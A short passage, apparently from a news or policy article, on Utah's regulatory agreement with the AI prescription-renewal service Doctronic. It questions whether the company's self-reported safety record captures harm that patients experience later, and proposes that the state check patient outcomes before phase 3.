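After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". But the contract requires the company to report harm only if it becomes aware of it, and a patient who has a bad reaction six weeks later may go to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic. Before phase 3, the state could call a sample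 of patients or check hospital records to find out whether the renewals that doctors approved turned out well.
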